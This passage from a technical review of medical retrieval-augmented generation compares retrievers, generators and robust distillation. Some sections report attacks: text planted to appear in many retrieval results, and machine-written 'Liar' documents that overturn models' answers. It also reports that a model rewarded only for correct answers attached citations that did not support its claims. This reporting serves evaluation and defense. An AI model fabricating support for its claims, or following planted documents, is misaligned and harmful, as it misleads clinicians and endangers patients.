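BGE-large's lead over BM25 also depends on a bigger index. The researchers cut each report into passages of 512 tokens, started a new passage every 128 tokens, and scored the report by its best passage. An average-length report therefore needs about 19 vectors, compared with 6 without overlap. Without overlap, BGE-large's Recall@10 dropped to 77.6%, slightly below BM25. Using only the first 512 tokens of each report and question, it was 66.0%.

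Better retrieval improved the answers less than these scores would suggest. GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of the questions correctly from memory, 80.1% with BM25's top five reports and 82.2% with BGE-large's, even though BGE-large had the right report in its top five ten points more often. Perhaps a similar case is often enough to suggest the right treatment. Some weaker generators depended more on the retriever. OpenBioLLM, a 70-billion-parameter medical model from 2024, scored 55.9% with BM25's first result and 63.1% with BGE-large's. (GPT-5.2 also graded the answers, and physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grades they checked.)

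### Merging specialists into one small model

Distilling from a large teacher is one way to improve a small retriever. Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, instead trained several specialist copies of a small model and combined their weights. They divided 1.4 million training pairs into four groups: real medical text, medical text written by a language model, web search, and general language tasks. They then used LoRA to train a separate copy of the same base model on each group. Because every copy starts from the same weights, the changes can be added together:

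merged weight = base + α₁(expert₁ − base) + α₂(expert₂ − base) + …

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in a medical expert and 0.45 in a search expert. If the experts' changes are multiplied by 0.8 and 0.4, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.56. The two changes partly cancel because they have opposite signs. Some versions of the method limit this cancellation by keeping only the largest changes and following the majority direction. The researchers chose the multipliers by trying combinations on a small set of development questions, and ten random tries worked about as well as a longer search.

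The merged model costs no more to run than one expert. The table gives average nDCG@10 on seven medical and five general tasks.

| Retriever | Parameters | Medical | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 0.532 | 0.515 |
| E5-large-v2 | 335 million | 0.654 | 0.576 |
| Merged Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.636 | 0.574 |
| BMRetriever | 2 billion | 0.645 | 0.560 |
| LLM2Vec | 3 billion | 0.635 | 0.597 |
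| Promptriever | 7 billion | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Merged Mistral | 7 billion | 0.693 | 0.639 |

The merged 0.6-billion-parameter model scores within 0.01 of the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models on medical tasks, but the 7-billion-parameter models remain well ahead. The merged model also loses to E5-large-v2, an older model about half its size. Dubovikov and colleagues used E5-large-v2 as a student, but the version compared here was not trained with their distillation.

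A fairer test of merging is to compare it with training the same base model on all 1.4 million pairs at once, which takes about the same computing time. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, training on all pairs at once gave an average of 0.591 over the twelve tasks, compared with 0.610 for the merged version. Merging also scored higher for the three larger base models. Khattab and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between merging methods mean little, but the advantage of merging over training on all pairs at once is more convincing because it appeared in all four base models.

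### Training on one hospital's notes

Published abstracts are a poor substitute for hospital notes, which are terse, full of abbreviations and often not in English. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever trained at University Hospital Essen in Germany on the hospital's own documents. The team used 100,000 each of radiology reports, discharge letters, pathology reports and surgical notes, covering 163,840 patients between 2018 and 2023.

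These documents had no labelled questions, so the team used a 10.7-billion-parameter language model to generate them inside the hospital's secure network. They split the documents into passages of up to 450 characters, and the model generated five question-answer pairs for each. After discarding badly formatted output, the team had 11 million pairs. They used 80% of these to fine-tune multilingual-e5-large, an open embedding model. Fine-tuning took about eight days on one H100 graphics card. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

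A physician checked 200 of the question-passage pairs used for training and found that in 36 the passage didn't answer the question, and another 12 had factual or medical errors. Training on these pairs still improved the retriever substantially. The retrieval test used questions that the language model had happened to write for more than one passage, and the retriever had to find all of each question's passages among 173,933.

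| nDCG@10 on German notes | Score |
|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large before training | 0.16 |
| After training on the original notes | 0.29 |
| After training on pseudonymized notes | 0.27 |
| BGE-M3, a multilingual model | 0.12 |

The version trained on pseudonymized notes, in which names and other identifying details were replaced, kept most of the gain. The team has published models trained this way, so other hospitals can start from them. The scores may be low partly because of the questions. A question that fits several patients' notes is likely to be generic, and passages the test counts as wrong may also answer it.

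The better retriever improved answers more when the system had more to search. When it searched many patients' documents, BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer, rose from 0.756 to 0.769. The share of matching word pairs rose from 0.179 to 0.197 in the results table, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 0.30. When the system searched only one patient's record, which is closer to ordinary ward use, BERTScore rose only from 0.778 to 0.781, because a single record has few passages that a retriever could confuse.

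The language model that wrote the training questions also wrote the test questions, which favours a retriever trained on its style. Physicians and medical students removed between 27% and 51% of the test questions they reviewed, but the remaining questions still share that style. All the notes came from one hospital in Essen, so the retriever may also have learned that hospital's templates. Arzideh and colleagues compared their model only with other dense retrievers, so it is unclear how BM25 would do on notes whose abbreviations match exactly.

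### Why a claim and its negation look alike

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that embedding models may give "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" very similar vectors, even though they mean opposite things. This is likely because a retriever is trained to place a question near its own passage and far from other passages, most of which are about something else. Matching the topic is usually enough to reduce the loss, so training does little to make the vector reflect whether a sentence affirms or denies something.

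A toy example with two numbers per vector shows the effect. Let the first number represent the topic and the second represent affirmation or denial. If the claim is (1, 0.1) and its negation is (1, −0.1), their cosine similarity is

(1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (1² + 0.1²) = 0.99 / 1.01 = 0.98

A neutral question about the topic, (1, 0), is equally close to the claim and its negation. If the question is worded to agree with the claim, the claim scores 1.00 and its negation 0.98, a gap that a small difference in wording or length could reverse.

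Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested whether retrievers can tell a document from a copy with one claim reversed. They used about 63,000 pairs, in which a language model had rewritten each document to change only that claim. In one example, a passage saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. The retrievers then scored both versions against the same search. Among pairs where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has eight billion parameters, did so in 58%, barely more than the 56% for a small model from the company Jina. Chance would give 50%.

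BM25's 84% shows that its scores are sensitive to small edits, but not that it can find the passage that disagrees with a claim. The searches name a topic but don't specify the original or the edited version, so the original isn't the correct answer. If an edit removes a word that the search contains, BM25's score falls, whichever version is true.

Sahoo and colleagues tested that harder task on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 research abstracts. Their systems searched for abstracts supporting 124 claims and abstracts contradicting 64. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average across claims in which each claim gets 1 if the first correct abstract ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on.

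| System | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and dense retriever combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense retriever with 25 negated searches | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense retriever with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The negation filter keeps only sentences containing one of 23 phrases such as "no evidence of". A small language model trained on medical text then picks out the sentences that contradict the claim.

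Sahoo and colleagues attribute the 0.023 to "semantic collapse", the loss of negation in the vectors. But that system also replaced the filter with a formula that lowered the scores of abstracts that seemed to support the claim, and they acknowledge that the formula may have suppressed real contradictions. With the same filter, the dense retriever and BM25 differ by 0.016, which on 64 claims is equivalent to one contradiction dropping from first place out of the results. Plain BM25 also failed. The filter and a search twice as deep together seem to have mattered far more than the choice of retriever.

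Success on 5,183 abstracts did not carry over to all of PubMed. In a public competition using 30 million abstracts, the filtered BM25 system ranked second at finding contradictions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 8.6 out of 100. Human assessors reviewed eight of the competing systems and found that three had identified no genuine contradictions.

### Typos, synonyms and planted documents

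Negation changes the meaning of a text but few of its words. A good retriever should ignore typos and synonyms, which change the words but keep the meaning. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) altered questions from four general, non-medical collections and measured how much each dense retriever's nDCG@10 fell.

Larger models generally handled misspellings better. The Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 17.4% of its score on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, when one word per question was misspelled, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 10.1%. Losses varied more between model families. On MS MARCO, a collection of short web searches, Contriever (110 million parameters) lost about 42%, BGE-M3 (561 million) lost about 17%, and three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 6%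 and 12%. But two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained for questions that need reasoning, lost about 27%, so size doesn't explain all of the variation.

Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every retriever's performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the whole question lowered it by 13% to 20%. On HotpotQA, where questions average 18 words instead of six, paraphrasing reduced performance by only about 3%. Li and colleagues suggest that longer questions have more redundancy, so one odd word matters less. Some of the drop also comes from unnatural test questions. One automatic synonym replacement turned a question about when a phone "came out" into one about when it was "arriving out", which no user would write.

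The stability tests left out BM25, but its weakness on misspelled words follows from how it works. If a doctor types "metfromin", BM25 won't match it to "metformin" unless the system corrects the spelling first. The other words in a long case history can make up for the loss, but the drug's name may be the only word that matters in a three-word search.

An attacker with full access to a dense retriever's weights can also plant text that appears in the results for many unrelated questions. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model was usually the most vulnerable. On HotpotQA, planted text reached the top 20 for 25% of questions with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Text written to attack one retriever almost never worked on another. This gives limited protection to a hospital using an unmodified open model, because an attacker can download the same weights.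 Controlling who can add documents to the archive is more dependable.

### Word matching, a small dense model or both

BM25 is the better low-cost choice when questions are long and specific and the hospital has no spare graphics card. It needs no training, and it beat the 33-million-parameter dense models on rare cases. Sahoo and colleagues chose it for PubMed because they considered a dense index of 30 million abstracts too large. At 768 numbers per abstract, the uncompressed vectors would take 92 GB. Product quantization at 96 bytes per vector would reduce this to 2.9 GB, but Thakur and colleagues found that compressing vectors to that size can make biomedical retrieval much worse.

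A dense model of a few hundred million parameters is better when users type short questions in their own words, or when the archive is large enough that similar passages can outrank the right one. BGE-large had the best retrieval scores on the case reports, and there is little evidence that a hospital needs a much larger model. In Li and Zhu's test, GPT-3.5 did no better with a 7-billion-parameter retriever than with BGE-base, which is about 65 times smaller. For questions about a single patient's record, the Essen results suggest starting with the retriever that is cheapest to run.

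Using BM25 and an embedding model together makes sense because they fail on different questions. Their results are often combined with reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each document across the two lists. A document in fifth place on both lists scores 2/65 = 0.031, more than one that is first on one list and fiftieth on the other (1/61 + 1/110 = 0.025). The method uses ranks because BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales.

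The measured benefit of combining retrievers is less clear than the reasoning for it. Sahoo and colleagues combined BM25 with a dense retriever, which raised the score for contradicting evidence from 0.109 to 0.385 but lowered the score for supporting evidence from 0.927 to 0.859. Li and Zhu combined two dense retrievers, BGE-base and MedCPT, and gained 0.2 percentage points on PubMedQA, well within the variation between runs. A hospital that already runs a small dense model can add BM25 at little cost and test the two, separately and together, on a few hundred of its own questions. Some of those questions should have a negative finding as the correct answer, because a combined list can still rank "evidence of tumour" beside "no evidence of tumour", and the generator must then distinguish them.

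## Small generators given helpful, irrelevant and misleading evidence

A generator in a RAG system receives a mix of useful, irrelevant and sometimes false passages. If a small generator could sort them reliably, it could look everything up instead of needing a large model's memorized knowledge. In tests from 2025 and 2026, retrieval alone did little to close the gap between small and large models on medical exam questions, and sometimes widened it. False documents misled both small and large models.

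### Whether retrieval makes up for a smaller generator

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic concluded that RAG systems for plastic surgery don't need large proprietary models. In *Performance Modeling of Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Sun, Genovese and colleagues (2026) tested Phi-3-mini, a general-purpose model with 3.8 billion parameters, and BioMistral-7B, which is trained on medical text. Both ran with 4-bit quantization. The team combined each model with three embedding models, two passage lengths and ten archive sizes, and asked each of the resulting 120 configurations 40 questions.

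The score, semantic similarity, measures from 0 to 1 how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer based on a surgical textbook. On questions that needed a single fact, BioMistral averaged 0.66 and Phi-3-mini 0.58. On questions that combined several facts, BioMistral dropped to 0.47, while Phi-3-mini barely changed, at 0.57. The choice of embedding model mattered about as much. Bio_ClinicalBERT, built for hospital notes rather than retrieval, lowered similarity by 0.17 compared with a small general-purpose model.

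A hospital can use these results to choose among small configurations, but they can't show that a large model is unnecessary, because the study didn't test one. It also included no run without retrieval. Semantic similarity is a weak test of correctness, since an answer that names the wrong nerve or dose can still be very close to the reference.

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) made both missing comparisons. They tested five open models with and without five retrieved documents, using four search methods and four archives: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks and two collections of online answers. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

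| Generator | No retrieval | Worst archive | Best archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieving from any archive made all three small models worse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trailed the 70-billion-parameter one by 3.6 points without retrieval and by 6.0 points with the best archive for each. The absolute scores are surprisingly high. This study reports 83.8% for the small Llama on one of the tests, while another study, described below, measured the same model at 67.2%. The comparisons within the table are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

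On questions with free-text answers, retrieval raised the average word overlap with reference answers by at most 1.2 points out of 100. The clearest gain was on BioASQ, a set of questions that experts wrote from PubMed papers, where searching PubMed raised the small Llama's score from 21.7 to 27.4. But word overlap is a weak measure of model quality. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B scored 13.64 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.56, which contradicts the paper's statement that the largest models were consistently stronger.

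Poor retrieval explains only part of this. Nourbakhsh and colleagues picked 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a language model judged that the retrieved documents contained enough information. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. These are the results with BM25.

| Generator | No documents | Relevant documents | Unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
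| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Relevant documents clearly helped the two Llama models but not the two Qwen models. Unrelated documents lowered every model's score to slightly below the 33% expected from guessing, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. This is a harsh test because, in real use, wrongly retrieved documents are usually on the right topic and don't outnumber the useful ones by four to one.

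*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at where the errors come from. In the study, 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgments about answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the 200 questions came from patients and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. MedCPT retrieved 16 passages for each question. On average, only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none were.

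With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of only two answers. But the share of essential facts that Llama's answers covered fell by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o.

Llama's accuracy also fell more than GPT-4o's when it cited irrelevant passages. Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one, compared with 97.1% and 95.2% for GPT-4o. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever found pages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. More than a third of Llama's references were to sources outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of those online.

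Kim and colleagues then improved the evidence in two steps. The generator first drafted an answer, which served as the new search query. A second 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the experts' labels, then removed irrelevant passages. With both steps and the best of six passage counts, Llama's accuracy on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, rose from 67.2% without retrieval to 76.2%. GPT-4o scored 92.2% without retrieval, so the improvement closed about a third of the gap between the two models.

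Exam questions may understate the value of retrieval, because models have often memorized the answers. On the rare cases that Lee and colleagues collected, retrieval considerably improved even GPT-5.2's answers. A small generator with a good archive could therefore beat a larger one without an archive on obscure or recent facts, but remain weaker on ordinary clinical reasoning.

### Answers based on false documents

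A false passage gives the generator a wrong answer to copy, whereas an irrelevant one is mostly a distraction. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* with 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. For each question, human assessors had already labelled real web pages as helpful or harmful, depending on whether the pages agreed with the medical evidence.

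The researchers added pages that a language model had written to mislead. Some reversed the facts in a helpful page. The most effective, called Liar documents, were written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. Each generator received a question and one document, and its answer counted as correct if it took the right position on the treatment. The table shows the results for neutrally worded general-health questions. The last three models are commercial systems whose sizes are not public.

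| Generator | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Reversed facts | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 0.4% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 34.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 37.1% | 2.6% |

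Model size made little difference here. GPT-4.1 answered 24 of the 27 questions correctly from memory, but one Liar document per question was enough to overturn nearly all of those answers. Differences of a few points between models mean little, because the hundreds of documents cover only the same 27 questions.

Stronger models had more of an advantage on COVID-19 questions. Llama 3 8B was right 57.9% of the time with a harmful web page and 19.2% with a Liar document, compared with 80.2% and 31.1% for GPT-5. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, this resistance may not carry over to the less publicized subjects that make up most of what a hospital looks up.

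The wording of the question also mattered. Some versions suggested the right answer, such as the true statement "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema". Others suggested the wrong answer, with the user saying they had heard the claim and didn't believe it. Without any document, this misleading wording lowered Llama 3 8B's score on general health questions from 81.6% with neutral wording to 59.2%, and GPT-4.1's from 88.9% to 66.7%. With a harmful document, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a distilled student, scored 53.1% when the wording suggested the right answer and 22.9% when it suggested the wrong one. A helpful document largely cancelled the effect of misleading wording, raising Llama 3 8B's score to 89.1%.

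A real search usually returns several documents, so the researchers also mixed helpful and misleading ones, but only with GPT-4.1. On general-health questions worded to favour the truth, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% with a Liar document alone. Adding one helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. Both scores are far below the 92.5% that GPT-4.1 reached with no documents.

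The balance of helpful and misleading passages had a much larger effect than their order. GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly when given eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, but only about 4% when given eight Liar passages and two helpful ones. The paper's summary says that helpful evidence can preserve robustness, but in these tests it did so only when helpful passages were in the majority.

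In another test, a reranker chose the ten passages from the whole collection. More than nine in ten of its choices were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral general-health questions correctly. However, the collection contained six machine-written documents for every helpful one, so about 77% of the documents were adversarial before any ranking. An attack would leave few hospital archives that unbalanced, but outdated advice could produce a similar imbalance. Just after the FDA changed its metformin rules in 2016, an archive might have held dozens of documents with the old advice and one with the new. It is unknown whether a small generator would benefit from a helpful majority as much as GPT-4.1 did.

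### Evidence written by a larger model

One way to avoid bad search results is to have a large model write the evidence. Chen, Myrzakhan and colleagues (2025), in *DRAG*, call this distilling RAG, but their method only adds the large model's notes to the small model's prompt. Because the small model's weights don't change, DRAG is prompting rather than distillation under the usual definition.

For each question, the large model writes a set of short factual notes. The software scores each note by summing its cosine similarity to the question and the large model's relevance rating, then discards the lowest-scoring notes. The large model then extracts relationships from the remaining notes. For the metformin question, one relationship might link "metformin" to "eGFR below 30" with the label "must not be used with". These links form a knowledge graph, which is shorter than the notes but loses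 some detail. The small model answers from the best notes, the best relationships, or both.

On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, small models scored much higher with the notes than with MiniRAG, a retrieval system for small models. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 52.7% to 73.6%, and Gemma 2 2B from 48.5% to 72.4%. Two other models, with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters, reached 72.8% and 74.4%. The gap between the best and worst of the four shrank from 12.6 points with MiniRAG to 2.0 with DRAG, which suggests that their accuracy with DRAG came mostly from the large model. In the paper's worked example, about the life cycle of insects, the notes explicitly include the correct option.

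DRAG therefore makes a small model more accurate but still needs the large one. The large model must write, rate and link the notes for every new question, which probably takes more computing than answering directly. The stronger argument for DRAG is privacy, because the small model can run inside the hospital and remove identifying details before the question is sent to the large model.

The main comparison used ordinary exam questions, with no deliberately misleading documents. DRAG doesn't search an archive, so a false page planted in the hospital's archive couldn't reach its generator. But DRAG also can't find a guideline newer than the large model's training data, and any mistake in the notes goes straight into the prompt. If small models follow false notes as readily as they followed the Liar documents, they will repeat most of those mistakes.

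### Rewarding claims that their sources support

Another option is to train the small generator to use evidence better. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on 38,000 trajectories produced by two larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then used GRPO, comparing eight attempts at each question by this reward:

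reward = correct × gate + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × searches

- **Correct** is 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise.
- **Support** comes from a separate, smaller model that estimates how likely each claim is to follow from the passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, support is the average score. If any claim falls short or has no citation, support is −0.5.
- **Gate** is 1 if support is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a right answer with an unsupported claim earns nothing for being right.
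- **Relevance** is the share of searches that return a passage close to the query.
- **Searches** is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. Without this penalty, the model could search excessively and cite many passages in the hope that one supports the claim.

Here are three invented answers to the metformin question. Each makes two claims after three relevant searches. Supported claims score 0.9 and 0.8.

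| Answer | Correct × gate | Relevance | Support | Searches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, both claims supported | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 1.59 |
| Right, one claim unsupported | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, both claims supported by the 2012 label | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the right answer that includes an unsupported claim. This encourages the model to stay close to its sources, even when they are out of date.

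The next table compares the training stages. Accuracy is the average over four medical tests. A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if GPT-5.5 judged that none of its cited passages supports it. The two reinforcement-learning versions started from the same trajectory-trained model.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with standard RAG | 59.36% | 17.7% |
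| Trained on trajectories | 69.64% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarded only for correct answers | 74.56% | 31.8% |
| Then given the full reward | 75.12% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.32% | 8.8% |

Imitating the larger models accounts for 10.3 of the 15.8 points gained, and rewarding correct answers adds 4.9. The rest of the reward adds only 0.6 and mainly improves the citations. The model rewarded only for correct answers learned to answer from memory and attach citations that didn't support what it wrote, and the full reward reversed this. Physicians who checked a sample of 300 claims found 29.9% unsupported for that model and 5.2% for the one given the full reward. The full reward also raised the safety score on a set of health conversations from 51.3 to 64.5 out of 100.

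Chen and colleagues measured resource use on one A100 graphics card, processing one question at a time. MedRAG is an untrained pipeline that searches several sources, and Search-R1 is an agent trained on general questions with a reward for correct answers. All four methods use 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Searches | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
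| Standard RAG | 59.36% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 485 |
| MedRAG | 66.20% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 512 |
| Search-R1 | 72.25% | 7.3 | 2.4 | 847 |
| MedAgent-R1 | 75.12% | 8.1 | 2.8 | 923 |

MedAgent-R1 takes 3.6 seconds longer per question than standard RAG and gets about 16 more answers right per hundred. A doctor waiting for one answer would probably accept the delay. The slowdown is more noticeable on a busy shared server, because at these speeds the card answers 444 questions an hour instead of 800. A hospital that can't train its own model could start with MedRAG, which is almost 7 points more accurate than standard RAG and takes 0.3 seconds longer. MedAgent-R1's reinforcement learning alone took about 55 hours on eight A100 cards, and the trained model was still 9 points less accurate than GPT-4o.

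The main experiments did not include deliberately misleading documents. The closest test replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 58.5% for the fully trained model, but only from 74.6% to 69.4% for the version rewarded for correct answers alone. (The paper says this test used a subset of 800 questions, yet the starting scores match the full-benchmark scores to two decimal places, so at least those figures probably come from the full tests.)

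Chen and colleagues take the larger drop as evidence that the fully trained model relies on its sources. That reliance could be a weakness when a source is false. The support score checks whether a claim follows from the cited passage, so a claim copied from a Liar document would pass. The training reward for correct answers discourages copying false claims only if the archive contains some, and this archive held clinical guidelines, drug information, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts. The fully trained model may therefore be easier to mislead than the version that cites its sources badly. Testing both versions on Amirshahi and colleagues' documents would show whether it is.

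## What image classifiers show about learning from a robust teacher

It is hard to measure how much of a teacher's resistance to misleading documents a student inherits, because nobody has an exact scale for how misleading a document is. This is easier with image classifiers, because an image is a grid of numbers and an attacker can change each one by a tiny, known amount. Robustness in this research means resistance to small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Researchers measure it with robust accuracy, the share of images the model still labels correctly after the changes.

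In most of these tests, an attack can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds the direction of change that would most increase the model's loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats, staying within the limit. The usual defense, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels.

### Matching the teacher on an altered image

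Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) combined adversarial training with distillation in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. They trained the student to give the same answer for an altered image as the teacher gives for the original.

loss = α t² KL(T(x)‖S(x + δ)) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy(S(x), y)

T(x) is the teacher's set of probabilities for the original image x, and S(x + δ) is the student's for the altered one. The true label is y, the temperature is t, and α sets the balance between copying the teacher and learning from labels. One training step runs as follows:

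1. The software takes a batch of images and looks up the teacher's probabilities for the originals, which it can compute once and store.
2. It adds a small random change to each image, then runs ten PGD steps to find an alteration that raises the student's loss on the true label.
3. The student labels the altered images, and the loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's for the originals.
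4. The software updates the student's weights. The next batch's attack targets the updated student, so it exploits whatever weaknesses remain.

The main student was MobileNetV2, an image model with 2.3 million parameters. It needs 1.4% as much arithmetic per image as the largest teacher, a WideResNet with 46.2 million parameters. Training the student took 41 hours on one graphics card, about as long as adversarial training, while ordinary distillation took 5 hours.

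The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between a model's predictions for the original and altered images.

| Teacher | Test | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, robust distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, normal training | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
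| ResNet18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 5.5% | not reported |
| WideResNet, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% |

With ordinary distillation, which used only unaltered images, the robust ResNet18 passed on 86% of its robust accuracy. The adversarially trained WideResNet was slightly more robust but passed on only 12%, and almost nothing on CIFAR-100.

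The student with the 5.5% result may have been trained partly on true labels. It labeled 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.4% for its teacher, which is unlikely for a student trained only to copy. Adding true labels sharply reduces how much robustness transfers. With the robust ResNet18 as teacher, giving labels just 5% of the weight raised the student's ordinary accuracy from 76.9% to 91.6% but cut its robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7%.

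Robust distillation worked much better, mostly because of the altered images. Adversarial training without a teacher gave MobileNetV2 a robust accuracy of 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. A robust teacher added about 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on CIFAR-100. Even the student of the teacher with no robustness scored 44.6%.

### Matching how the teacher reacts to small changes

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that ordinary distillation loses nearly all of the teacher's robustness. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, their teacher scored 59.4% under an attack that changed each color value by less than 1/255 of its range, while the student scored 1.5%. They gave the true labels half the weight, a setup in which Goldblum and colleagues had also seen robustness disappear.

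Ordinary distillation compares the teacher and student only on the training images, so the two can behave differently on slightly altered versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distillation loss on an image is zero and both models score the correct class 4 points above its closest rival. Each step of an attack cuts this lead by 0.3 points in the teacher and 0.8 in the student. After eight steps, the correct class still leads by 1.6 points in the teacher but trails by 2.4 in the student, which therefore gives the wrong label.

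Shao and colleagues add a term that penalizes this difference, a method called input gradient alignment.

added term = λ ‖∇ₓ L(student) − ∇ₓ L(teacher)‖

L is a model's cross-entropy loss on the true label, and ∇ₓ L measures how fast that loss changes with each color value. Training needs no attacked images. On ImageNet, the student's robust accuracy rose from 1.5% to 37.5%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.2%. On CIFAR-10 at the full eight steps, ordinary distillation scored 6.0%, gradient alignment 17.8%, robust distillation 20.7%, and gradient alignment combined with robust distillation 27.5%. The teacher scored 56.7%.

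They also offer a proof that the student can be at least as robust as its teacher. It assumes a perfect student, whose loss is zero on every image in the dataset, and local linearity, meaning that each model's scores change in a straight line within the range of the attack. The argument has three steps. Zero distillation loss means that the two models give the same scores f to the original image. Zero alignment loss is supposed to mean that those scores also have the same slopes. Two straight lines with the same starting point and slope are identical, so for any small change ε,

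f_S(x + ε) = f_S(x) + ε·∇f_S(x) = f_T(x) + ε·∇f_T(x) = f_T(x + ε)

If no such change can alter the teacher's label, none can alter the student's.

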